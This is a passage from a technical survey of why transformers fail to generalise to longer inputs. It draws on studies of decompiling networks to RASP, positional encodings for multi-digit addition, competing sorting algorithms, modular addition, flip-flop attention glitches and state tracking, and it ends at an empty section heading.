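Zhou, Bradley and colleagues conjectured which tasks extend to longer inputs, but left open whether a trained network contains the program in question. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, tested this by converting small trained transformers into programs. Their method first rewrites the whole network as a program in a language similar to RASP, which can run to millions of lines. It then removes every part that doesn't affect the output and, where possible, replaces what remains with simple operations. They count the conversion as successful if the program matches the network's answers on at least 90% of inputs of up to 150 tokens.

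A network trained to find the most frequent letter in a string was converted into a program of 16,201,616 lines, which the method cut to three. The three-line program computes each letter's share of the string and outputs the letter with the largest share. In networks that copy lists with no repeated items, the method recovered the induction head that Zhou, Bradley and colleagues had proposed.

Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. On eight of the eleven algorithmic tasks, networks generalised to the longer inputs with at least some settings, and the researchers could extract a program for each of these tasks. For parity, binary addition and copying with repeats, no network generalised and they could not extract a program. Two networks that copied lists without repeats were both perfect at the training lengths, but at 101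 to 150 tokens one scored 99.1% and the other scored zero. The researchers could extract a program only from the first. This is more direct evidence for the underdetermination step than accuracy alone, because the two networks also differ internally.

Networks that generalise to longer inputs tend to be the ones from which a short program can be extracted, but there are exceptions in both directions. The method extracted programs for nine of the 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules) on which networks generalised. It may miss a simple algorithm in a network because it works only if a linear operation can stand in for the network's normalisation steps. On another task, two of ten networks yielded programs, although none of the ten reached 90% accuracy at the longest lengths.

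The failures on parity and addition are also limited evidence about learned algorithms, because those networks never mastered the short inputs. At the training lengths, the best addition network was right on only 50% of sums and the parity network on 93.9% of inputs, so neither is an example of a network that learned a successful but different algorithm. Six other networks are better examples, since they scored at least 99.4% at the training lengths but did poorly at the longest ones. When Huang and colleagues required a match only on short inputs, the method got past its first stage for three of the six and failed for the other three. The diagnosis step is described in terms of a learned algorithm that differs from the intended one, but some networks may have no compact algorithm to compare. For the three successes, the program matches the network on short inputs but does not reproduce its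 behaviour on long ones, so it can't explain why the network fails there.

### When the network has never seen position 60

A transformer may also fail on a longer input for a reason unrelated to the rule it learned. In the simplest positional encoding, each position has its own list of trainable numbers. If no training example reaches position 60, the numbers for that position keep their random starting values. A failure there shows only that the network received a meaningless signal.

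Zhou, Bradley and colleagues placed short examples at random points in a longer window so that every position got some training, as did Huang and colleagues. Models still failed at parity and addition in ordinary notation, so untrained positions don't fully explain the failures.

A longer sum can contain unfamiliar distances between tokens even when every position is familiar. When two $n$-digit numbers are written on either side of a plus sign, matching digits are $n+1$ tokens apart. Sums of up to 10 digits therefore involve distances of at most 11, but an 11-digit sum needs 12. A network that still looks back 11 tokens will find the digit next to the right one. Zhou, Alon and colleagues often saw this kind of mistake when they trained networks on up to 10 digits and tested them on 11. When they rewrote the sums so that matching digits were side by side, the networks confused neighbouring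 digits of the answer instead.

Many newer encodings work with distances. They add a number $b(i,j)$ to the attention score when token $i$ looks back at token $j$. The ALiBi encoding subtracts a penalty proportional to the distance, so $b(i,j) = -r\,|i-j|$. FIRE, which worked best in Zhou, Alon and colleagues' tests, uses

$$b(i,j) = f\!\left(\frac{\psi(i-j)}{\psi(\max\{L, i\})}\right), \qquad \psi(x) = \log(cx+1)$$

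where training sets the function $f$ and the numbers $c$ and $L$. The distance can never exceed $i$, so the fraction stays between 0 and 1 however long the input is, and $f$ never receives a value outside that range. The researchers combined FIRE with randomised positions, which number the tokens of a short example with, say, 3, 17, 40 and 62 instead of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The order stays the same, and high numbers become familiar.

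They trained networks on reversed sums of 1 to 40 digits with index hints and compared four options for encoding position: FIRE, two other encodings, and no encoding at all. In the best of ten runs for each option, networks with FIRE were right on more than 98% of 100-digit sums, which are 2.5 times the training length. The other three options got visibly worse beyond 60 digits. The task and notation were the same for all four, so the handling of positions accounts for the difference. Without index hints, however, none of the four extended to longer sums, and networks with FIRE did poorly even on 40-digit sums.

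Abacus embeddings give digits in the same column the same position label, which helps the model match them as index hints do, but without adding tokens. Hard-ALiBi, a stricter variant of ALiBi, restricts some attention heads to a short window of recent tokens. Hou and colleagues combined it with Turing Programs, scratchpads that break a computation into small local updates like those of a Turing machine, and reported that addition extended to longer numbers. Because their method changes both the encoding and the written steps, its success cannot be attributed to the encoding alone.

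### Same recipe, different seeds

The figure of 98% at 100 digits comes from the best run. Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained ten networks with FIRE that differed only in their starting weights. All ten were perfect at the training lengths and had almost the same, near-zero training loss, but their accuracy on 100-digit sums varied widely. Tests of 15 combinations of three sets of starting weights and five orders of the training examples showed that the order mattered too. Accuracy on long sums also rose and fell during a single training run. Anil and colleagues had already found that networks with the same training accuracy on parity differed on longer strings depending on settings such as the learning rate.

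The errors suggest that most of these networks had learned something close to addition. Excluding two runs that got almost every 100-digit sum wrong, more than 90% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit. A network following a very different rule would be unlikely to get 99 digits out of 100 right. Mistakes were also about as common with a carry as without one.

Slips at a constant rate don't fit either. Suppose that a network gets half of its 100-digit sums right and that its errors are independent. It then makes a mistake in about 0.7% of digits, and at that rate it should also get about a quarter of 40-digit sums wrong. The actual networks made no errors at 40 digits. Their error rate must therefore rise once the sums exceed the training lengths, which suggests a nearly correct procedure that becomes less dependable on unfamiliar inputs. The quus argument contrasts one exact function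 with another and leaves little room for a case like this. (On other tasks, different seeds lead to different mechanisms altogether, as the next section describes.)

### Remedies that postpone the collapse

Barman and colleagues set out to test six remedies from the literature and concluded that many help but none removes the sudden collapse. They tried three of them on addition, mostly with small pretrained language models:

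- A column decoder replaces each number in the prompt with a single vector. A separate component with access to the aligned digits writes the answer, starting from the ones.
- Auxiliary number training leaves the text as it is but adds numerical information to it, and trains the model to represent things like carries and the length of the answer.
- An Abacus-style encoding labels the columns.

The table shows the percentage of sums that three of the models got entirely right.

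| Model and longest training numbers | Method | Training lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M, 6 digits | Plain text | 94.7 | 15.9 | 0.0 |
| | Column decoder | 99.3 | 59.3 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | Plain text | 76.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Auxiliary training | 98.5 | 73.4 | 10.4 |
| | Abacus-style encoding | 91.8 | 72.9 | 34.2 |
| Lucie-7B, 30 digits | Plain text | 98.6 | 13.6 | 2.3 |
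| | Auxiliary training | 99.1 | 33.6 | 8.2 |

All the remedies raised accuracy just past the training lengths, but all the models did badly three or four digits further on. The Abacus-style encoding did best there, although auxiliary training gave the same model better results at the training lengths. Three different language models with the column decoder scored within one percentage point of one another at one to two digits past the training limit, so the decoder they shared was probably the bottleneck.

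Barman and colleagues tested the remaining ideas on a different task, deciding whether all the numbers in a list are positive. A prompt that spelled out the procedure (assume yes, read from left to right, and switch to no at the first negative number) helped Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on short and medium lists but not on long ones. In small transformers trained from scratch, they compared giving only the answer with writing out every step, and ordinary attention with a modified version. When the models wrote out every step, performance still collapsed, but on longer lists.

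They read these results as a failure to follow rules, but acknowledge that longer numbers test two abilities at once, representing the number and applying the procedure to it. Their experiments do not fully separate the two. The experiments also do not show how far the collapse can be postponed, because the models that worked with ordinary text had neither reversed digits nor index hints. With both, Zhou, Alon and colleagues' best network handled numbers 60 digits longer than those it was trained on.

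### What this does to the diagnosis step

Errors on parity are good evidence about which algorithm the model learned. In the experiment with 30-bit strings, the test inputs had no new lengths or positions, and the errors followed a pattern that a running tally with occasional mistakes would not produce. Errors on addition in ordinary notation are much weaker evidence, because the network may only be pairing the wrong digits.

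Finding the right digits is arguably part of addition, since someone who keeps adding the wrong columns hasn't learned the schoolbook method. By that standard, the learned procedure differs from the intended one. But the difference may lie in how the network locates digits in the input, in which case we can infer little from the failure about whether it can add and carry.

The successful remedies also do not show what the failed networks had learned, because researchers trained a new network for each notation and encoding. A network trained with index hints can add 100-digit numbers, so the task is learnable in that form, but a network trained without them might still have learned a poor rule for carrying. Finding out requires examining the kinds of mistakes that particular network makes or the program inside it.

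The variation between seeds further limits the conclusion. If one trained transformer fails at 100 digits, another with the same design, data and training accuracy may succeed, so each result is evidence about that network and not about transformers in general. The best of ten runs shows what a method can achieve, but someone who trains a single network and tests it only at the training lengths can't tell whether it will work on longer inputs.

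## Sorting, and two algorithms with the same training accuracy

The addition networks in the previous section varied with their random seed, but most of their errors looked like lapses in a nearly correct procedure. In sorting, the starting weights can determine which of two procedures a network learns. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers that all sorted short lists perfectly, but only some of them could sort long ones.

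### Removing the second attention layer

In most of the experiments, a network reads 16 different whole numbers in random order, followed by a separator, and writes them out from smallest to largest. After writing 19, for example, it has to find the smallest number in the list that is larger than 19. The task doesn't depend on where a number stands in the list, so the researchers left out positional encodings. Unfamiliar positions therefore can't explain a failure on longer lists. Each network has two layers with one attention head each, although one layer is enough to sort a list without repeats.

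Training ran for 60,000 steps, each using 4,096 new random lists, for a total of about 246 million lists. The networks reached 100% accuracy early, and their loss then fell to near zero. They were all trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights.

Gatmiry and colleagues then switched off the second attention layer in each trained network. Accuracy on whole lists either stayed at 100% or fell to about zero. They call the networks that still worked single-stage and the others two-stage. (Switching off the first attention layer broke every network.) Only the two-stage networks sorted much longer lists almost perfectly, up to a list of every possible value.

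Of the cases so far, this is the most direct evidence for the underdetermination step. The networks had the same design, data and training accuracy, yet they work differently inside and give different answers on long lists.

### How each solution finds the next number

Suppose a list contains 19, 23, 31 and 40, among other numbers, and the network has just written 19. In a single-stage network, attention typically gives most weight to 23 and some to 31 and 40. On average, about 3.6 numbers each receive more than 4% of the attention. Sometimes a wrong number such as 31 receives the most, and the network still writes 23. Gatmiry and colleagues hypothesise from this that attention gathers a few candidates and that the later parts of the network, which process each token separately, select the next number from them.

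A two-stage network narrows the search first, at least when the gap to the next number is of ordinary size:

1. The first attention layer looks for numbers a little above 19. It gives the most weight to the correct one about 86% of the time.
2. The network combines this rough guess with the current number to form the second layer's query, which determines what that layer attends to.
3. The second attention layer concentrates on the range between the current number and the guess. It gives the most weight to the correct number about 99.5% of the time.

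If the guess is 31, the second layer only has to rank the numbers between 19 and 31 correctly. To test this, the researchers set the current number to 250 and forced the first layer to attend to a number of their choice. The second layer then usually attended most to a number between 250 and the chosen one. As the researchers raised the chosen number, the number the second layer attended to most also rose, then levelled off at around 300.

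The two layers also split the work by gap size. When the next number is only one higher, most two-stage networks get it right even with the second attention layer switched off, but they need that layer for wider gaps. Gatmiry and colleagues think this split helps on long lists because the second layer can handle wide gaps, which lets the first specialise in telling close neighbours apart.

### Close neighbours are rare in short lists

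The longer the list, the closer together its numbers have to be. If a list holds $K$ different numbers between 1 and $N$, the average gap between neighbours in the sorted list is

$$\frac{N+1}{K+1}$$

The table applies this to values from 1 to 256. It also gives the share of neighbours that are exactly 1 apart, which is $K/N$, and how often a random list contains eight consecutive numbers, such as 101 to 108 (in any order).

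| Numbers in the list | Average gap | Neighbours exactly 1 apart | Sets of eight consecutive numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.1 | 6% | about one in 128 million lists |
| 128 | 2.0 | 50% | 0.87 per list |
| 256 | 1 | 100% | 249 per list |

Isolated pairs of consecutive numbers, such as 53 and 54, are common in training, at almost one per list, so a network that couldn't handle them would not score 100%. Crowded stretches are rare in training. All 246 million training lists together should contain about two sets of eight consecutive numbers, while a single list of 128 numbers contains nearly one on average.

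The single-stage networks fail on shuffled runs of consecutive numbers even when the list is no longer than those in training, so length itself does not cause the failures. Long lists expose a weakness that almost never shows up on random short lists, much as long carries did in the Neural GPU.

The researchers checked this by varying the length of the training lists. With 32 numbers per list, two-stage networks made no errors on a run of 32 consecutive numbers, although the expected frequency of such a run in training is about $10^{-39}$. Single-stage networks got 89% of the numbers right on the same test. With 64 numbers per list, where close neighbours are more common, single-stage networks also scored 100% on such runs. But longer training lists contain fewer wide gaps between neighbours, and every network failed abruptly once gaps exceeded a certain size. That size shrank as the training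 lists grew.

Yan, Swersky and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Execution Engines*, had already seen transformers confuse close numbers. They trained on lists of up to eight numbers, and accuracy fell below 10% on lists of 100. Attention also became less focused as the lists grew, which is a separate reason for failure. When they added a learned mask that hid the numbers already written, the network sorted lists of 100 without error.

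The single-stage result partly supports the diagnosis step. Failure on long lists correctly indicates that these networks do not compute sorting, even on lists of 16 numbers. But their method may be sound and only too imprecise for crowded lists, since training on longer lists removed the errors on consecutive runs without adding a second stage.

### Choosing the solution before training starts

Training begins from small random weights, and their typical size, or starting scale, turns out to matter a great deal. Gatmiry and colleagues trained 100 networks per setting on lists of 16 numbers, with values up to 128:

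| Starting scale, layer 1 | Starting scale, layer 2 | Two-stage networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.010 | 26% |
| 0.010 | 0.013 | 100% |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0% |

Their explanation is that a layer with larger starting weights develops useful structure sooner. If the first layer learns to sort before the second becomes useful, training does little to make the second contribute. Networks steered this way mostly behaved like others of their type on longer lists, although some did worse when the second layer's scale was too large.

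The difficulty of the task matters too. Nearly all networks were single-stage when values went up to 64, and most were two-stage when they went up to 512. Using more numbers to represent each token had the opposite effect. With values up to 256, every network was two-stage at 32 numbers per token, and none was at 80. It seems that networks tend to use the spare layer when the task is hard to do with one.

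### Finding the minimum, and the appeal to simplicity

The sorting result conflicts with a common expectation that simpler solutions generalise better. *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity* (2025), for example, calls simplicity "a reliable indicator" of whether a model will work beyond its training domain. In sorting, the solution that uses only one of the two attention layers fails on long lists, while the one that uses both succeeds.

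Gatmiry and colleagues also trained the same kind of network to find the smallest number in a list, with values up to 4,096 and repeats allowed. Different seeds again produced single-stage and two-stage solutions, but this time the single-stage networks did better on longer lists, so the more complex solution is not always better.

The reason again lies in which inputs become common. Two-stage networks go wrong when many numbers lie close to the minimum, which is rare among 16 numbers and increasingly common in longer lists. Single-stage networks cope better with these lists but worse with repeated numbers. Repeats are difficult because their shares of attention add up. If the minimum has attention score $a_1$ and each of $n$ copies of the next number has score $a_2$, the minimum receives more attention than all the copies together only if

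$$a_1 - a_2 > \ln n$$

Ten copies require a margin of 2.3, and a hundred require 4.6. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the extra layer helps produce such margins, but they studied this task less closely than sorting. A third task involves repeatedly subtracting the largest coin that fits into a sum of money. On this task, networks that relied more on the second layer tended to do better on longer inputs, though the correlation was weaker than in sorting.

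Counting attention layers is only one way to measure simplicity. By another measure, a single-stage sorter might be the more complex of the two if it needs elaborate rules to choose among its candidates. The experiments therefore refute a rule based on the number of layers in use, but leave open whether another measure would predict the results. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports datasets on which more complex solutions generalise better. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), a survey, notes that classical learning theory has a proof linking generalisation to the simplicity of a class of models, while newer accounts rely on the simplicity of individual models and have no such proof.

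Under the RASP-L conjecture from the previous section, a trained transformer should be likely to extend to longer lists, because sorting has a short program that works at every length. With equal starting scales, about three quarters of these networks did not, which is a related difficulty for the conjecture.

### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) made an earlier claim, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, that networks learn different algorithms for the same task. They trained transformers on addition modulo 59, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, and described two solutions, both with 100% accuracy.

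Both solutions place the numbers around a circle. With 12 numbers, each step is 30°, so 10 sits at 300° and 3 at 90°. The clock solution adds the angles to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, so the answer is 1. The pizza solution finds the point halfway between the two numbers. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the network can read the answer from the slice of the circle that the midpoint falls in.

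The two methods should differ in how strongly they favour the right answer. For inputs $a$ and $b$, modulus $p$ and a whole number $k$ that sets the spacing on the circle, let $w = 2\pi k/p$. The scores for a possible answer $c$ are

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The extra factor in the pizza score shrinks to zero when the two numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, as is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings. One pizza network got only 32.8% of sums right when Zhong and colleagues kept just one of its circles, and 91.4% when they kept three. They also found that networks with ordinary attention tended towards the clock algorithm, while those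 with fixed, uniform attention tended towards the pizza algorithm.

Other researchers dispute that these are two algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) treats them as different low-level versions of one abstract procedure. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, arguing that the clock doesn't arise naturally in practice. They compared hundreds of trained networks and re-examined two that Zhong and colleagues had published. The supposed clock network had the same disc-shaped internal pattern as the pizza network, and its activity also depended on the difference between the inputs. The dispute isn't settled, and Memana (2026) still describes the two mechanisms as "qualitatively different" in *A Counterexample to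 Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*.

Whether two networks run the same algorithm therefore depends partly on how abstractly one describes it. One could also describe both kinds of sorting network as following the same abstract procedure of repeatedly finding the next larger number. For modular addition, there are only $59^2 = 3{,}481$ possible inputs and both solutions handle them correctly, so the question concerns only the networks' internal computation. The sorting networks, however, give different answers to the same lists, which matters to a user whether or not their algorithms count as the same.

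### More heads, more layers and pretrained models

The link between solution type and success on long lists depends on having one head per layer. When Gatmiry and colleagues gave each layer two heads, every network was single-stage, and all of them worked on longer lists. So did networks with one layer and two heads. A single-stage solution therefore doesn't in itself prevent a network from handling longer lists. With four layers of one head each, networks that relied only on the first attention layer again failed on longer lists, while those that used more layers succeeded.

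These are tiny networks trained on random numbers, whereas language models have many heads and usually some form of positional encoding. The researchers leave open whether the seed similarly determines which solution a larger model learns from natural data. There is some evidence of similar splits elsewhere. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained transformers from hundreds of seeds on reversed addition with index hints, using numbers of up to 35 digits. At many model sizes, accuracy on 40-digit sums formed two clusters, one high and one low, which an average over a few seeds would hide. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, even where the most common result jumped suddenly.

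Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, fine-tuned pretrained language models, including one with 160 million weights, to follow a series of up to 100 rearrangements of three or five objects and report the order after each. They found two mechanisms. Some models combined neighbouring rearrangements, then combined the results, so each layer covered twice as many rearrangements as the one before. Others first worked out whether the rearrangements so far amounted to an odd or even number of swaps, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then identified the correct one among those left.

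Sometimes only the order of the training data decided which mechanism a model learned. Both kinds of model were accurate up to roughly the training length and then deteriorated sharply, but those without the odd-or-even step generally stayed accurate for longer. Models with that step often still got the odd-or-even part right on series too long for them to track the objects. Li and colleagues could make models learn the mechanism with that step by first training them to predict only whether the number of swaps was odd or even.

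## Remembering one bit over a long text

Following a series of rearrangements is an example of state tracking, which means keeping track of something that changes over the course of a text. In the simplest case, this is a single bit, which some instructions overwrite and others leave unchanged. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) turns this case into a test named after the flip-flop, an electronic circuit that stores one bit. Transformers that make no mistakes on typical strings still make occasional mistakes on unusual ones, even though they only have to look up one earlier token.

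### Write, ignore, read

A flip-flop string alternates between instructions and bits. The instruction *w* (write) stores the bit that follows it, *i* (ignore) leaves the stored bit unchanged, and *r* (read) must be followed by the stored bit. Here is a short example:

| Instruction and bit | w 1 | i 0 | w 0 | i 1 | i 1 | r ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored bit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The answer is 0 because only the latest write matters. Copying the nearest bit, copying the first bit written and choosing the most common bit would all give 1.

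A recurrent network can keep the bit in its state, while a transformer can look it up using two layers, as Liu and colleagues show. The first layer can label each bit with the instruction before it, and the second can fetch the most recently written bit.

Their training strings have 512 tokens, which makes 256 pairs of an instruction and a bit. About 80% of the instructions are ignores, 10% are writes and 10% are reads. The test strings are just as long, but "sparse" strings contain 98% ignores and "dense" strings only 10%. What grows in the sparse strings is the distance over which the network has to remember the bit. For a read late in the string, the probability that the latest write is more than 100 pairs back is

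$$0.9^{100} \approx \frac{1}{38{,}000} \text{ in training}, \qquad 0.99^{100} \approx 37\% \text{ in sparse strings}$$

A transformer in these experiments trained on 160,000 strings with about four million reads, of which only about 70 reached back that far.

### Occasional errors, and a small network without them

Apart from a few runs that never learned the task, the transformers made no errors on 26,508 reads from ordinary strings. On sparse and dense strings, most of them made occasional errors, which Liu and colleagues call attention glitches. The error rate varied widely between random seeds and even from one point in training to another. The errors were not concentrated at particular distances.

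An LSTM with one layer and 133,000 weights, compared with the standard transformer's 19 million, made no errors on the same tests in any of 100 runs. It was trained on only a twentieth of the data, which would include three or four reads that reach back more than 100 pairs. The ordinary strings therefore contain enough information to learn the rule, at least for a network whose design suits it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that recurrent networks might fail at much longer distances.

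More recent recurrent designs have passed a much longer test. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) trained networks with 275 million weights on lists of 8 to 256 assignments to variables. When each assignment replaced an old value, as in a flip-flop, the recurrent networks remained accurate up to 64,000 assignments. Transformers got worse as soon as the lists exceeded the training lengths if they had no positional encoding, and at about ten times those lengths if they used RoPE, a common encoding.

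Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers to find a remedy. Adding sparse and dense strings to the training data worked best by far, and 6 of 25 networks trained this way made no errors. But these networks had trained on such strings, so this doesn't test whether a network can extend the rule to them by itself. Longer training on ordinary strings reduced errors on sparse strings but increased them on dense ones, and network size had no consistent effect.

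Other remedies changed the training method. Randomly switching off half the numbers that represent each token reduced errors on sparse strings about a hundredfold. Penalising networks for spreading their attention widely reduced errors about tenfold. Neither reliably eliminated errors, and some networks focused their attention sharply on the wrong write.

### How attention spreads out

Longer inputs dilute attention, because softmax gives every token a share. Suppose that the scores of $n$ tokens differ by at most $d$. One token gets the most attention when it scores $d$ more than all the others, so no weight can exceed

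$$\frac{e^d}{e^d + n - 1}$$

If $d$ stays fixed, this limit falls towards zero as the text grows. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, call this effect dispersion. They prove that it must eventually happen in any transformer that meets four conditions:

- The input tokens come from a finite vocabulary.
- Attention covers all the tokens.
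- Every layer computes a continuous function.
- The temperature, a number that divides the scores before softmax, stays above zero.

Under these conditions the scores can't grow without limit, so some fixed $d$ applies to texts of every length. The theorem doesn't give a value for $d$, but Veličković and colleagues measured it in two of Google's Gemma models, using a computer program of about 4,000 tokens as input. The average over attention heads was 5.7 in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger one, with maximums of 14.8 and 32.7. The table shows the largest possible weight for three values of $d$.

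| Largest score difference | 1,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7 | 23% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 96% | 18% | 2% |
| 14.8 | over 99.9% | 96% | 72% |

An average head can't focus on one token even in a text of 1,000 tokens, but the sharpest heads can in very long ones. With a difference of 32.7, one token could receive 99% of the attention in a text of a trillion tokens. Dispersion is therefore inevitable in theory, but whether it matters in practice depends on which heads a task relies on.

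A small weight doesn't always lead to a wrong answer either. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a transformer by hand that reports whether a string starts with a 1. It was right on every string tested, up to 1,000 bits, although its confidence fell towards 50% as the strings grew. Transformers that learned the same task from examples sometimes failed on longer strings.

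Chiang and Cholak solved this by multiplying the attention scores by the logarithm of the length. If the right token scores $c$ more than the others, its advantage becomes $c \ln n$, and its weight becomes

$$\frac{n^c}{n^c + n - 1}$$

For any $c$ above 1, this approaches 100% as the text grows. The theorem no longer applies because the scores now increase with length. The same change helped machine translation models with longer sentences.

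*Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) uses a similar factor whose size the network learns, and reports some improvement even when it is added to already trained models. In *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025), this factor helped models with nearly every positional encoding tested find a passkey hidden in a long text. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces softmax with a function that can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero, but notes that dispersion is not the only obstacle in long texts.

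Veličković and colleagues propose lowering the temperature to sharpen attention when it is spread out. They tested this on a small network trained to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Without the remedy, accuracy fell from 98.6% on 16 items to 53.8% on 1,024. Sharpening the trained network's attention raised accuracy on 1,024 items only to 57.7%. They point out that the wrong item can receive the highest score, and sharper attention then makes the error worse.

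### Finding the latest write

Dispersion is unlikely to be the main cause of the flip-flop errors, because the test strings have no more tokens than the training strings, and sparse strings contain only about a fifth more ignored bits. The task is also difficult because the network has to find the most recent write, which depends on both a token's type and its position.

These two requirements can conflict. Suppose a single attention head gives a bit $c$ points for being a write and subtracts $b$ points for each pair of distance, much as the ALiBi encoding does. In a dense string, several writes may come in a row, and to put 95% of its attention on the latest, the head needs $b$ to be about 3, since $e^{-3}$ is about 5%. In a sparse string, a write 100 pairs back then loses about 300 points, so $c$ must be about 300 for the write to outscore the ignored bits nearby. A smaller $b$ would make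 sparse strings easier but dense ones harder. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' results, in which fixed positional encodings such as ALiBi helped on dense strings but had no clear benefit on sparse ones.

*TRA* (2025) attributes failures on longer inputs to this kind of conflict between a token's identity and its position. *Unique Hard Attention* (2025) explains them more formally, arguing that softmax attention with fixed numerical precision can't locate the most recent of several matching tokens. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) also excludes the flip-flop from the building blocks of tasks on which it predicts transformers will generalise to longer inputs. The theory uses C-RASP, the successor to RASP-L, and its predictions matched the paper's experiments.

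The answer changes if precision may increase with length. *PaTH Attention* (2025) proves that, for any length, a two-layer transformer with its new positional encoding can solve the flip-flop task almost perfectly. The bits of precision needed grow only logarithmically with that length.

### Replacing many steps with a few layers

Parity and the flip-flop are both finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states and a rule for updating the state after each input. If $q_t$ is the state after input $\sigma_t$, the rule has the form

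$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t)$$

Applying it one step at a time to 100 inputs takes 100 steps, but a transformer has far fewer layers. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, show how it can manage with fewer by combining updates before it knows the state. For the flip-flop, each update is "set to 0", "set to 1" or "keep". When two neighbouring updates are combined, the later one wins unless it is "keep". Eight updates then take three rounds:

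| Round | Remaining updates |
|---|---|
| Start | set 1, keep, set 0, keep, keep, keep, keep, keep |
| 1 | set 1, set 0, keep, keep |
| 2 | set 0, keep |
| 3 | set 0 |

Each extra round doubles the number of updates covered, so seven rounds cover 128. Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can imitate any finite automaton in this way, with a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the input length. A fixed number of layers is enough for many automata, and one layer that counts the ones is enough for parity.

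They call such solutions shortcuts because the solutions need fewer sequential steps. Unlike shortcuts in the earlier sense, these can be exactly right on every input up to a chosen length. But a network may learn one only partly, as the parity failures on unfamiliar counts show.

In experiments with 19 automata and strings of 100 inputs, the best of 20 transformers scored above 99% on each automaton. On parity, transformers did worse when strings were longer or had an unusual proportion of ones, much as Anil and colleagues' models had. Randomly shifting the positions helped only partly. An LSTM kept perfect accuracy, as did a transformer that wrote out each state and gave more attention to recent tokens.

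Failures on longer strings are harder to diagnose because a network can run out of layers without having learned a wrong rule. A network that combines updates in pairs over exactly seven rounds can be right on all strings of up to 128 updates and fail when there are 129. The failure shows that the network lacks a procedure that works for every length, but the network may still combine every pair of updates correctly.

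### State tracking in language models

The fine-tuned models that Li and colleagues studied combined rearrangements in much this way, with no evidence of step-by-step updating. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied ordinary-language texts in which things are put somewhere, removed or moved. The models they examined gathered the relevant information at the last token, once it was clear what the question was about, rather than keeping an up-to-date record as they read.

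To handle removals, the models attached a tag to the removed item that suppressed it everywhere. Tang and colleagues predicted several kinds of error from this mechanism and then found them in the models' answers. Disabling the tag partly fixed the problem. These results support the diagnosis step better than accuracy alone would, because the researchers identified the faulty procedure before checking for the errors it should cause.

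Some researchers try to give transformers more sequential steps by running the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for longer inputs. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) found that this let models track state over well longer sequences than larger ordinary transformers could, though accuracy still approached chance on much longer ones. *PAR* (2026) attributes part of the problem to drift in the network's internal state over the repetitions. Models can also write out every update, but *LEAPS* (2026) reports that many models do this on long inputs and reach their output limit before they finish. Carrying a counter through hundreds of written steps also causes problems.

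*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* tested the commercial models Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two versions of GPT-6, and all did well when each assignment replaced an old value. Their accuracy fell to chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens when a new value depended on the old one, as in *x = x + 5*, or when variables swapped values. Smaller pretrained models did much worse when the same updates appeared as changes to spreadsheet cells, so failure on one format is weak evidence that a model can't follow the updates at all.

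### Do glitches cause hallucinations?

In their flip-flop paper, Liu and colleagues suggest that attention glitches cause some of the errors in which a language model contradicts the text it was given. As a first check, they translated flip-flop strings into stories in which Alice turns a light on or off while Bob eats fruit. Language models with up to 20 billion weights became less accurate as the stories grew longer. They don't claim to have confirmed their hypothesis, which concerns lookups inside a model, and they acknowledge that it's hard even to define which part of a network counts as performing a lookup.

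Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues later came closer to testing it in *Born a Transformer* (2025). They gave Llama and Qwen models strings of up to 50 characters and asked which character followed the last occurrence of a given character, a task they consider equivalent to the flip-flop. The models struggled with this, and also when asked about the first occurrence, which theory predicts to be easier for transformers, so limits on attention can't be the whole explanation.

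Veitsman and colleagues then asked models to copy paragraphs of about 500 tokens of meaningless Latin-like text. Errors mostly began at tokens that occurred more than once with different continuations, where a model can easily carry on from the wrong place. Glitches should produce this kind of error. However, the same models copied passages from recent scientific papers perfectly, so the effect may be smaller in meaningful text. The researchers also didn't trace individual errors to particular attention heads, so the link to everyday hallucinations is plausible but unproven.

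### The right token, but too little precision

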